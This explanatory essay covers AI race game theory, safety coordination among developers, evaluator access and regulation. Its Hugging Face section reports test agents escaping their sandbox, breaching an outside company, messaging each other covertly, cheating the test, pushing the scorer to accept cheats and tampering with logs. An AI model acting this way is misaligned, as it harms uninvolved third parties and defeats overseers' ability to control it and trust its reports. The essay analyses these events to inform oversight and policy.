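Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. The teams don't care who wins when e = 0, while a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

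In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team also adds a risk of ε to the races it would have won anyway, which are 1 in n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its choice alone. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth.

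Teams have more information in the other two cases. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams and then for five, calculated from the report's formulas with e = 1.

| What each team knows | µ = 1 | µ = 4 | µ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50%, 80% | 0%, 20% | 0%, 0% |
| Only its own | 67%, 83% | 8%, 33% | 2.1%, 1.6% |
| Everyone's | 67%, 83% | 23%, 45% | 12%, 27% |

The risk falls as µ rises, because cutting corners can't make up for a large gap in capability. Lower enmity (e) also reduces the risk. With µ = 1 and no information, halving e makes two teams completely safe.

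In this table, more information never makes the race safer. Teams that know everyone's capability can see when a race is close, and a leader with a strong rival just behind takes more risks. This doesn't always hold outside the table. When enmity and µ are both low, public information can be safer than private information, though no information is still the safest.

Five teams are usually more dangerous than two, with one exception in the table. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five. If µ is high enough, this outweighs the danger from extra competition.

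### Whether more firms make the race more dangerous

Economists have returned to the question since then, and Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University has worked on two models with apparently opposite answers.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. In the model, when more firms share a fixed amount of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

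When the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they race to build AGI even though each expects it to do the firm more harm than good. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe even if it stayed out of the market, so it might as well try to win. Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for a firm and that its rivals have a 20% chance of causing one. Staying out then has an expected value of −20. If the firm joins, the risk rises to 22%, but it has a one-in-five chance of gaining 20 if there is no catastrophe. Joining has an expected value of about −18.9, so the firm joins, although it would much prefer that nobody built AGI.

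In this model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on how many firms there are. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra on safety. Limiting every firm's computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous when there are few firms. A firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly may persuade its rivals to slow down.

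The earlier model comes from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). Every player develops its own version of a technology and decides how loosely to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe in which every player loses 1. The loosest restrictions anyone chooses determine the risk, which makes this a weakest-link problem. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and a number α measures how strongly the contest favours the most powerful technology.

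Any player with tighter restrictions than the loosest player can relax them and become stronger without adding to the danger. In equilibrium, everyone therefore chooses the same level. The player who values the prize most determines how low the risk can go, because that player is the most tempted to go further. If risk rises in proportion to looseness, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

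1 / (1 + [N² / (N − 1)] × [(1 + π/N) / (α × π)])

where N is the number of players and π is what the prize is worth to the keenest one. With π = 0.1 and α = 3, the chance is 6.7% for two players, 4.5% for five and 2.6% for ten. With α = 30 it is 42% for two players and 21% for ten. A player that values winning at only a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe may thus accept a terrible risk if a small advantage is likely to decide the contest.

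In Polborn's model, two players are the worst case, and more players make things safer. Armstrong and colleagues find the opposite in most cases because their assumptions differ. In their model without information, a team's recklessness matters only if that team wins. With ten teams, each wins one race in ten, so each bears only a tenth of the danger it adds, while cutting corners improves its chance of winning by the same amount as before. In Polborn's model, the player that goes furthest endangers itself whether or not it wins the prize, so the danger to it hardly changes with the number of rivals. But the benefit of going further shrinks, because with more rivals a slightly more powerful technology is less likely to make the difference between winning and losing.

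The disagreement is therefore about whether losers can cause a catastrophe and how much a small advantage is worth when there are many rivals. Unlike in Polborn's earlier model, firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model also divide a limited stock of resources, so each firm's share shrinks as the number of firms grows. In Polborn's model, imposing restrictions takes no resources.

Polborn's result also offers limited reassurance, because it holds only if the player who values the prize most values it at no more than what it would lose in a catastrophe. If the prize were worth three times that much, three players would be more dangerous than two. The result also assumes that newcomers value the prize no more than existing players do. With α = 3, going from two players to five raises the risk from 6.7% to about 18% if one newcomer values the prize at 0.5 instead of 0.1. Finally, the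 result covers only the safest equilibria. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible, and adding players doesn't change that.

Polborn's assumption that any developer can cause the catastrophe seems to fit AI better than the assumption that only the winner can, since models from several companies are in use at the same time. His assumption that restrictions are free is harder to accept, because testing takes staff and computing power that a company could use for its next model.

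### When firms can watch each other

Players in the models above choose only once, but real developers can see what their rivals release and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed.

Safety research advances at a constant rate, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or behind the level that safety research has reached. If it goes beyond that level, a disaster could end both firms' profits, so the firm that is behind faces the same risk. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

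The outcome depends on the hazard, roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time while the firms race. The two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which equal 0.5 and 1 when g = 1/2, α = 2 and β = 1.

Below the lower cutoff, the firms race, and they earn more than they would if both kept pace with safety. Under the definition used here, they therefore have no collective action problem with each other, however badly the race might turn out for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Firms that also cared about the damage to society would find it easier to hold back.

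Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather keep pace with safety, but both racing is also an equilibrium. This is close to the stag hunt. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader whose rival never slows down gets slightly more by racing (0.3448) than by slowing down briefly (0.3396), so it races. The leader would slow down if its rival would too.

Above the upper cutoff, the two firms can keep pace with safety research, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival does not. But if safety research is already far behind, the leader may still race because it would lose too much by waiting for the research to catch up.

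Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. With g = 0.9, they are 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms would hold back at a much lower risk than before. In the model, the firms cannot speed up this research, but real developers do a great deal of it themselves.

Fudenberg and Koh's results conflict with two earlier claims. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of a shared disaster doesn't affect whether to deploy or wait, because the same term appears in every player's payoff and cancels out. This holds if a player's own choice doesn't affect the chance of disaster. For example, subtracting 10 from every number in the table of careful and hasty developers changes neither developer's best choice. But a leader that decides how far to go beyond safety does affect the chance of disaster, so the size of the risk matters a great deal.

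The second conflict is with Armstrong and colleagues' warning that information can make a race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose progress stays hidden until they deploy a model. Such a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. For hazards between the cutoffs, restraint can last only if the delay before the rival notices is short enough, so openness makes the race safer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams can use information only to see how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also use it to check whether a rival is keeping its word. An outside evaluator who reports on a company's unreleased models could shorten the delay, which is one argument for giving evaluators access.

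### An experiment with paired players

All of these models assume that the players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited participants online, paired them up and told each to act as a company developing a technology. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

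In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe opponent, it earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1, while against an Unsafe opponent, it earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

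Players who chose Unsafe development risked a setback that would wipe out their earnings if they won or tied. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% cap, a player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Under the 60% and 90% caps, but not the 10% cap, two players who always choose Unsafe do worse than two who always choose Safe. In a typical nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. By a simple calculation from the rules, two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 each under the 10% cap, 27 under the 60% cap and 7 under the 90% cap. Even under the 90% cap, the temptation to choose Unsafe is strong, because a single Unsafe move against someone who always chooses Safe wins the race and brings an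 expected 99 points.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but there was almost no difference. They also expected a player's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

The researchers added the 10% cap after the first wave of data. According to the test statistics, players chose Unsafe somewhat more often under this cap than under the higher ones, though one chart's caption mistakenly says the opposite. The direct effect of the cap was not significant in the main regressions.

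The more interesting results came from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns without a prediction registered beforehand. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent just had. In the fullest regressions, an opponent's Unsafe move roughly doubled the odds of an Unsafe reply when the player's own last move had been Safe. The evidence was weaker in the type of model originally planned, where the effect just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

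The finding about falling behind, which gives the study its name, is less secure. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this was statistically significant only in the analysis that also controlled for each player's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates generally linked being further ahead with more Unsafe choices. Falling behind may well make people reckless, but this experiment is not strong evidence that it does.

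Even the clearer pattern doesn't establish that one player's move caused the next, because, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, both players' choices depend on everything that has happened in the race so far. Everyone also played against a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Players could earn twice as much per round by playing Unsafe, and might have done so even without a rival.

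The biggest difference from the race models is that the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk. Players could hurt their opponent by winning, but could not destroy the opponent's project or harm a bystander. The experiment therefore resembles the situation of a company that may ruin itself with a faulty product. It did not test whether people would hold back to avoid a shared disaster, which is the central question in the models of Polborn and of Fudenberg and Koh.

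### What models and laboratory games can show about real firms

A counterexample from a model can refute a general claim. Adding competitors need not increase danger, and rivals who care only about profit need not race. Anyone who claims that either happens in AI development now has to explain which assumptions hold and why.

In the game between two developers, one payoff determines whether they need enforcement or only reassurance. That payoff can't be derived from a theoretical model, and nobody has measured it for any pair of real companies. It includes the value of a few months' lead, which could be very large if the leader's AI speeds up its own research, or small if customers switch to the next model as soon as it comes out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attempts to separate impatience for profits, disregard for the danger to others, and the contest with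 rivals as reasons for racing. The distinction is useful because an agreement between rivals deals mainly with the last two, while an impatient company might hurry even if it had no competitors.

Real companies are also more complex than single players making one choice. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can be more or less careful, that it can neglect safety without meaning to, and that outsiders may not be able to tell whether it has kept an agreement. They assume that companies care only about profit to see how bad things could get, not because they believe it. Employees and executives may have strong views about what they are building. RAND's own model of international competition suggests that incentives will keep favouring faster development, but RAND likewise says that the model leaves out much of the complexity of the present race.

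Public statements by AI companies don't establish whether their interests agree or conflict, because a company could make the same statement in a prisoner's dilemma, in a stag hunt, or out of public spirit. A company that calls for regulation may be worried about everyone's safety. It may also want rules because they would bind its rivals and relieve the pressure on it to cut corners, as Bueno de Mesquita suggests.

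Laboratory games show that people can respond to a rival's move in ways that their general attitude to risk does not predict. But they are weak evidence of how a company's board would act, because a board has lawyers, investors and months to decide. The players in this experiment also knew the exact payoff of each choice and saw their opponent's last move on the screen, whereas developers don't know their real payoffs and often don't know what their rivals are doing.

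A better experiment could let one player's recklessness wipe out both players' earnings, and include people who develop the technology alone for comparison. Developers' own records would be even more useful. If a company regularly shortened its safety tests in the weeks after a competitor's launch, and companies without a close competitor did not, that would be much better evidence of a race to the bottom than any of these models.

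## Why safety depends on more than one developer

A company can decide how carefully it builds its own models, but the safety of AI also depends on others. The company's failures can harm people who have never dealt with it. Without outside scrutiny, it may miss those failures, or notice them and carry on. Its rivals, over whom it has no authority, partly determine how much time and money it can spend on safety. These are the usual reasons for thinking that safe AI takes action by several parties.

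If one company's mistake can hurt another, safety depends on several developers being careful. They could each do this without speaking to one another. They need an agreement or government rules only if something, such as competition, keeps them from being careful separately.

### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

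On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to show their full ability. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI said its test environment was meant to keep the agents off the internet. They got out anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, apparently because it seemed a likely place to find the test's answers. Much of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

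The agents ran code in Hugging Face's production systems, accessed credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked one other outside service. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers, so most of the damage fell on people who had no part in the test. Amodei treats the incident as a serious warning but accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic cost was minimal.

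At least six organisations took part in the response. Hugging Face contained the attack and investigated it. OpenAI stopped its agents and hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check its main findings. The agents had exploited JFrog's software inside OpenAI, and OpenAI had already reported one flaw to JFrog on 6 July. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, examined the agents' behaviour.

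For several days, Hugging Face had a record of the attack but had not identified the culprit. OpenAI had the culprit's records but didn't notice anything suspicious until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI linked its records to the attack the next day, presumably with some help from what Hugging Face had published.

But OpenAI could have prevented the attack by itself. On about 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, and they decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day. According to OpenAI, the guardrails on its public products would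 have classified the activity as unsafe, but it wasn't using them in the test.

The incident is good evidence that Hugging Face's safety depended on OpenAI's care as well as its own. It doesn't show that OpenAI needed an agreement with Google or Anthropic before it could stop a test. We also can't infer much from it about how bad such failures could become. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a forecast by the head of a rival company, though he also pointed out that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents.

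### What outsiders can add

OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs before any outsider did, but that didn't lead to a decision to stop. The company says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand what the agents' messages to each other meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Outsiders may not see more than the staff do, but they have less reason to keep a test running and can tell the public what went wrong.

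*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an outside investigation in which two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that agents discovered a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked for days to make the scoring program accept the cheats and tried to tamper with logs. Blocking the agents' route to the internet would protect other companies from the next test, but it would not reduce the agents' tendency to cheat.

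The investigators had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as later saying that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators gave a personal opinion that the incident was a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get.

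METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the training that produced the behaviour and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests shorter ones first to get the basic facts out.

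Companies can learn from a published report on another company's accident without having the same one. OpenAI published its findings and presented them at Black Hat, a security conference. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Sharing reports is especially useful when companies use the same contractor. Meta and Google both had test failures in 2026 with the contractor Irregular. If a contractor makes the same mistake with every client, a report from one client could help the others avoid it.

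But a company that publishes such a report faces embarrassment and legal trouble, while its competitors learn from it without facing either. California has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Companies that expect lawsuits have a reason to write less down. This is an argument for making incident reports compulsory, because companies could then no longer save themselves trouble by keeping quiet.

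### How much the evaluators may see

In October 2026 Anthropic began to let outside evaluators work inside the company. It reasoned that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators could see that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and must not hold equity in the company they assess.

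OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations, on different terms. The table gives the main arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six staff with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
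| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Narrow access; needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control | Six staff for four months; OpenAI can withhold some information and chooses whom they may interview |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
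| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | "Deep access", without a public definition |

METR has its strongest position at Anthropic. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. These terms may have been hard to negotiate, since CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak.

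Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the team's right to explain publicly how OpenAI limited its work. That right matters a lot because readers of the final report will at least know what the team couldn't examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions of its assessment in advance.

These arrangements fall short of the employee-like access for evaluators that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this complaint, though Mowshowitz was still glad of the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them. Mother Jones went further, arguing that no assessment is truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI,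 but the terms the magazine describes are public.

The companies also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator who is too harsh may not be invited back. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat created the same problem when they hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published an experiment in 2013 in which auditors were instead assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, but somebody other than the companies would have to run it.

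Developers also have legitimate reasons to limit access. Each additional person who can see a model's code or parameters gives attackers another target, and evaluators have security problems too. METR, an evaluator, disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. That theft was minor, but stealing an unreleased model would be serious.

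Outside evaluation requires at least two parties, the developer and the evaluator, and a contract between them, but it doesn't require competitors to coordinate. Competitors matter only if a company is afraid to act on what the evaluators find.

### What a developer can afford to do

Fear of falling behind competitors can affect a developer's safety commitments. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company must have as its models become more capable. Until February 2026, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version it adopted that month no longer commits it to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

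This is direct evidence that a developer's willingness to stop can depend on its rivals, though it is only one company's judgement, and the change also suited Anthropic commercially. The change also leaves a problem that no single company can solve. If three developers are level and each will pause only when it is well ahead, none will pause, even if all three have inadequate safeguards.

In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That promise doesn't mention competitors, but it depends on what Anthropic believes, which outsiders can't check. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objected that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out he was wrong.

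Competing developers can show some restraint even without an agreement. In 2026, OpenAI paused its hacking tests for a day or two in July, and Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by about two months. The delay may have been easier for Anthropic because it had just released a new top model, and a company with something new to sell can wait more easily than one that is losing customers.

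A developer can be careful even if its rivals aren't. But it gives up more the longer it holds back, and how much it gives up depends on what its rivals do in the meantime.

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful, in what he calls a "race to the top". He tells new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

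The spread of embedded evaluators fits his account. Anthropic announced its commitment in September, Altman promised to match it almost at once, and OpenAI had signed contracts two months later, all without anyone negotiating a treaty. But OpenAI copied the idea more fully than it copied Anthropic's terms, which suggests a limit to this kind of competition. Job applicants and customers can easily tell whether a company has outside evaluators, but it's much harder for them to tell how much those evaluators may see.

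To lead a race to the top on safety, a company must also keep competing to build more capable models. Amodei admits that his strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that trains more capable models to set a good example may give its rivals another reason to hurry.

### What the companies have promised each other

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei's essay of September 2026, proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Only the first step was binding, and only on Anthropic. The essay links to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but signing it doesn't oblige a company to do anything.

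Evaluators come first because the other steps depend on them. Rivals that agree to slow down must be able to check on each other, and an evaluator working inside both could do that without revealing either one's secrets. Amodei compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees, though METR lacks the state power that bank supervisors have.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported the essay but doubted that research would slow down. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would help with misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved.

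On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

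The accord's text, much of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". A company could do nearly everything in it alone. The exception is a promise to meet and establish standards and best practices. Companies did not agree to limit their speed, and the accord provides no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Six companies could therefore fulfill their commitments while applying six different standards.

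| Promise or proposal | Who has committed to it | Who checks | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic | METR | Began in October |
| The same | OpenAI, through Altman's public promise | Four outside assessors | Pilots with narrower access, announced in November |
| Internal controls, audits and board oversight (the accord) | Six companies | An auditor each company chooses, and its own board | Anthropic and OpenAI have named outside evaluators |
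| Common limits on the pace of AI | Nobody | Nobody | A proposal, now part of Amodei's outline for a law |
| Coordination with China | Governments, not companies | Not settled | The White House has taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents |

The promises that AI companies have begun to keep are about their own conduct. No company has signed a commitment to limit the pace of development, which would require each to rely on its rivals. This is roughly what one would expect if competition is the main obstacle, but some companies may also think such a limit is a bad idea, as do some people outside them.

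### The case against slowing down

Trump's main objection is competition with China. In May 2026 he cancelled a ceremony for an order on AI because he disliked the text, and told reporters that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". According to Fortune (2026), he later signed an order without a ceremony that set up a voluntary review of new models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms he gave the companies in September as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

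This objection accepts a large part of the safety argument. If the United States can't slow down because China won't, then whether one party can slow down depends on its rivals, and the same reasoning applies between companies. Trump rejects the idea that the rivals could be persuaded to slow down together, and he may be right. Even if he is, an American company that wants more time for testing would have a reason to want better relations with China, as well as with its competitors at home.

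Amodei shares the worry about China but draws a different conclusion. He wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and prevent the theft of models, so that the United States can slow down a little and stay ahead. This works only if the restrictions can preserve an American lead longer than the delay.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has also opposed an industry-wide slowdown and supports the accord instead. He said it was a significant step that every major American developer had agreed to internal controls and several layers of audit. He argued that this should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended, a point he also made at the White House, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

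Wanting thorough audits without delay is reasonable if the audits are good. OpenAI's failures in July were failures of control and attention, and a strict auditor might have caught them without anyone training models more slowly. But an audit that takes three months delays a model's release by three months, unless the company releases the model before the audit is finished. Anyone who holds this position has to explain what happens when a model is ready before its audit is.

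If AI speeds up medicine, a slowdown would also mean that some people die waiting for treatments. Amodei takes this seriously, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a catastrophe were as bad as losing 200 years of AI's benefits (an invented figure), a delay that lost one year of benefits would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. People who think the danger is tiny, or that extra time wouldn't reduce it, can therefore oppose a delay without being reckless.

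Amodei rejects a full pause for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first depends on others refusing to pause. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part. If he would not, his objection rests on his view of the risks and benefits, and better coordination wouldn't change his mind.

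### A large lead, a single project or a law

A developer far enough ahead could be careful without anyone's agreement. Suppose it reaches a dangerous level of capability 12 months before its nearest rival. It could spend eight months on safety and still release its model four months ahead. Competition doesn't force a developer to cut corners on safety as long as it knows it has a lead and can finish the work within that lead.

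But four months later the rival reaches the same level, perhaps without having done any of the safety work. The leader has made its own model safe and given everyone else a year to prepare, but it hasn't made the rival careful. The leader could use the time to publish its methods, or to find and repair weaknesses that the rival's model might exploit, but these would help only if others adopted the methods or installed the repairs.

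No developer seems to have a lead like that now. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released their latest top models within nine days of each other in November. But release dates don't show what companies have in their laboratories, which can be substantial, as with OpenAI's unreleased research model. A company that can't see its rivals' unreleased models can't be sure how long its own lead is.

The leading developers could instead merge into a single project. OpenAI's 2018 charter contained a voluntary version of this idea, a promise to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. If everyone capable of competing had joined, a merged project would have no rivals to hurry it.

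Merging the developers into one project would itself take a lot of coordination. The companies have different owners and investors, and they would have to agree on who controls the project and who gets the profits. Governments would have to approve the merger and prevent new competitors from starting up. A project in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to carry on, and they might speed up when they heard about it.

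Merging developers into a single project would remove the pressure from competitors, but it would also give whoever ran the project a great deal of power. The project could still make mistakes that harm outsiders, as OpenAI did, and customers would have no rival product to switch to. With no rival laboratory whose results could reveal its errors, it would need outside evaluators even more than today's companies do.

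A law has an advantage over a voluntary promise because it binds companies that would never have agreed to it. In November Amodei proposed a US law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a general power to control the pace of frontier AI development. He wants states to be free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

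Because laws take time, Amodei also wants voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

Companies can also obey a law without taking it seriously. Mowshowitz suspects that a legal requirement for risk reports would be easy to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law, and kept a separate policy as its real one. So although a good law doesn't need the companies' consent, it does need inspectors who understand the models, courts that will enforce penalties, and companies that pass on bad news.

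Liability for harm is a simpler alternative, but it works only for damage that a company could pay for. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company can lose no more than its $500 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 billion. A $10 billion precaution that removes the risk would be well worth it for society, but the company would spend more than it expects to save. For much the same reason, Amodei wants regulation as well as liability.

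A national law also doesn't bind developers in other countries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and leave people free to use current, safe AI. It would deal with the problem of foreign rivals more thoroughly than any promise among American companies could. But it would need more cooperation than any other proposal here, since every country able to make such advances would have to join or be kept from making them.

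A law or treaty would still involve coordination, but governments would command it instead of developers agreeing to it voluntarily. Of these alternatives, only a large lead lets a developer be careful entirely alone, and it protects the world only until someone else catches up.

### When an agreement protects the companies

An agreement between competitors to slow down may also reduce competition. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rival companies to delay their next products could easily look like one. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

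A good motive doesn't exempt an agreement from US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous, and left it to Congress to make exceptions. AI companies that wanted to agree on a limit to the pace of development would probably need such an exception.

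Technical standards are safer, but they can hide the same problem. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million over an agreement with Daimler about diesel cars. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. In meetings about cleaner exhaust, the three companies had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required, although each had the technology to do so.

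A slowdown can also favour the leading developer. Suppose a rival is three months behind, and both then work at half speed. The gap in capability stays the same, but the rival now needs six months to reach the leader's current level, so the leader can sell the better product for twice as long. New companies may suffer most if they also have to pay for audits that a large developer can easily afford.

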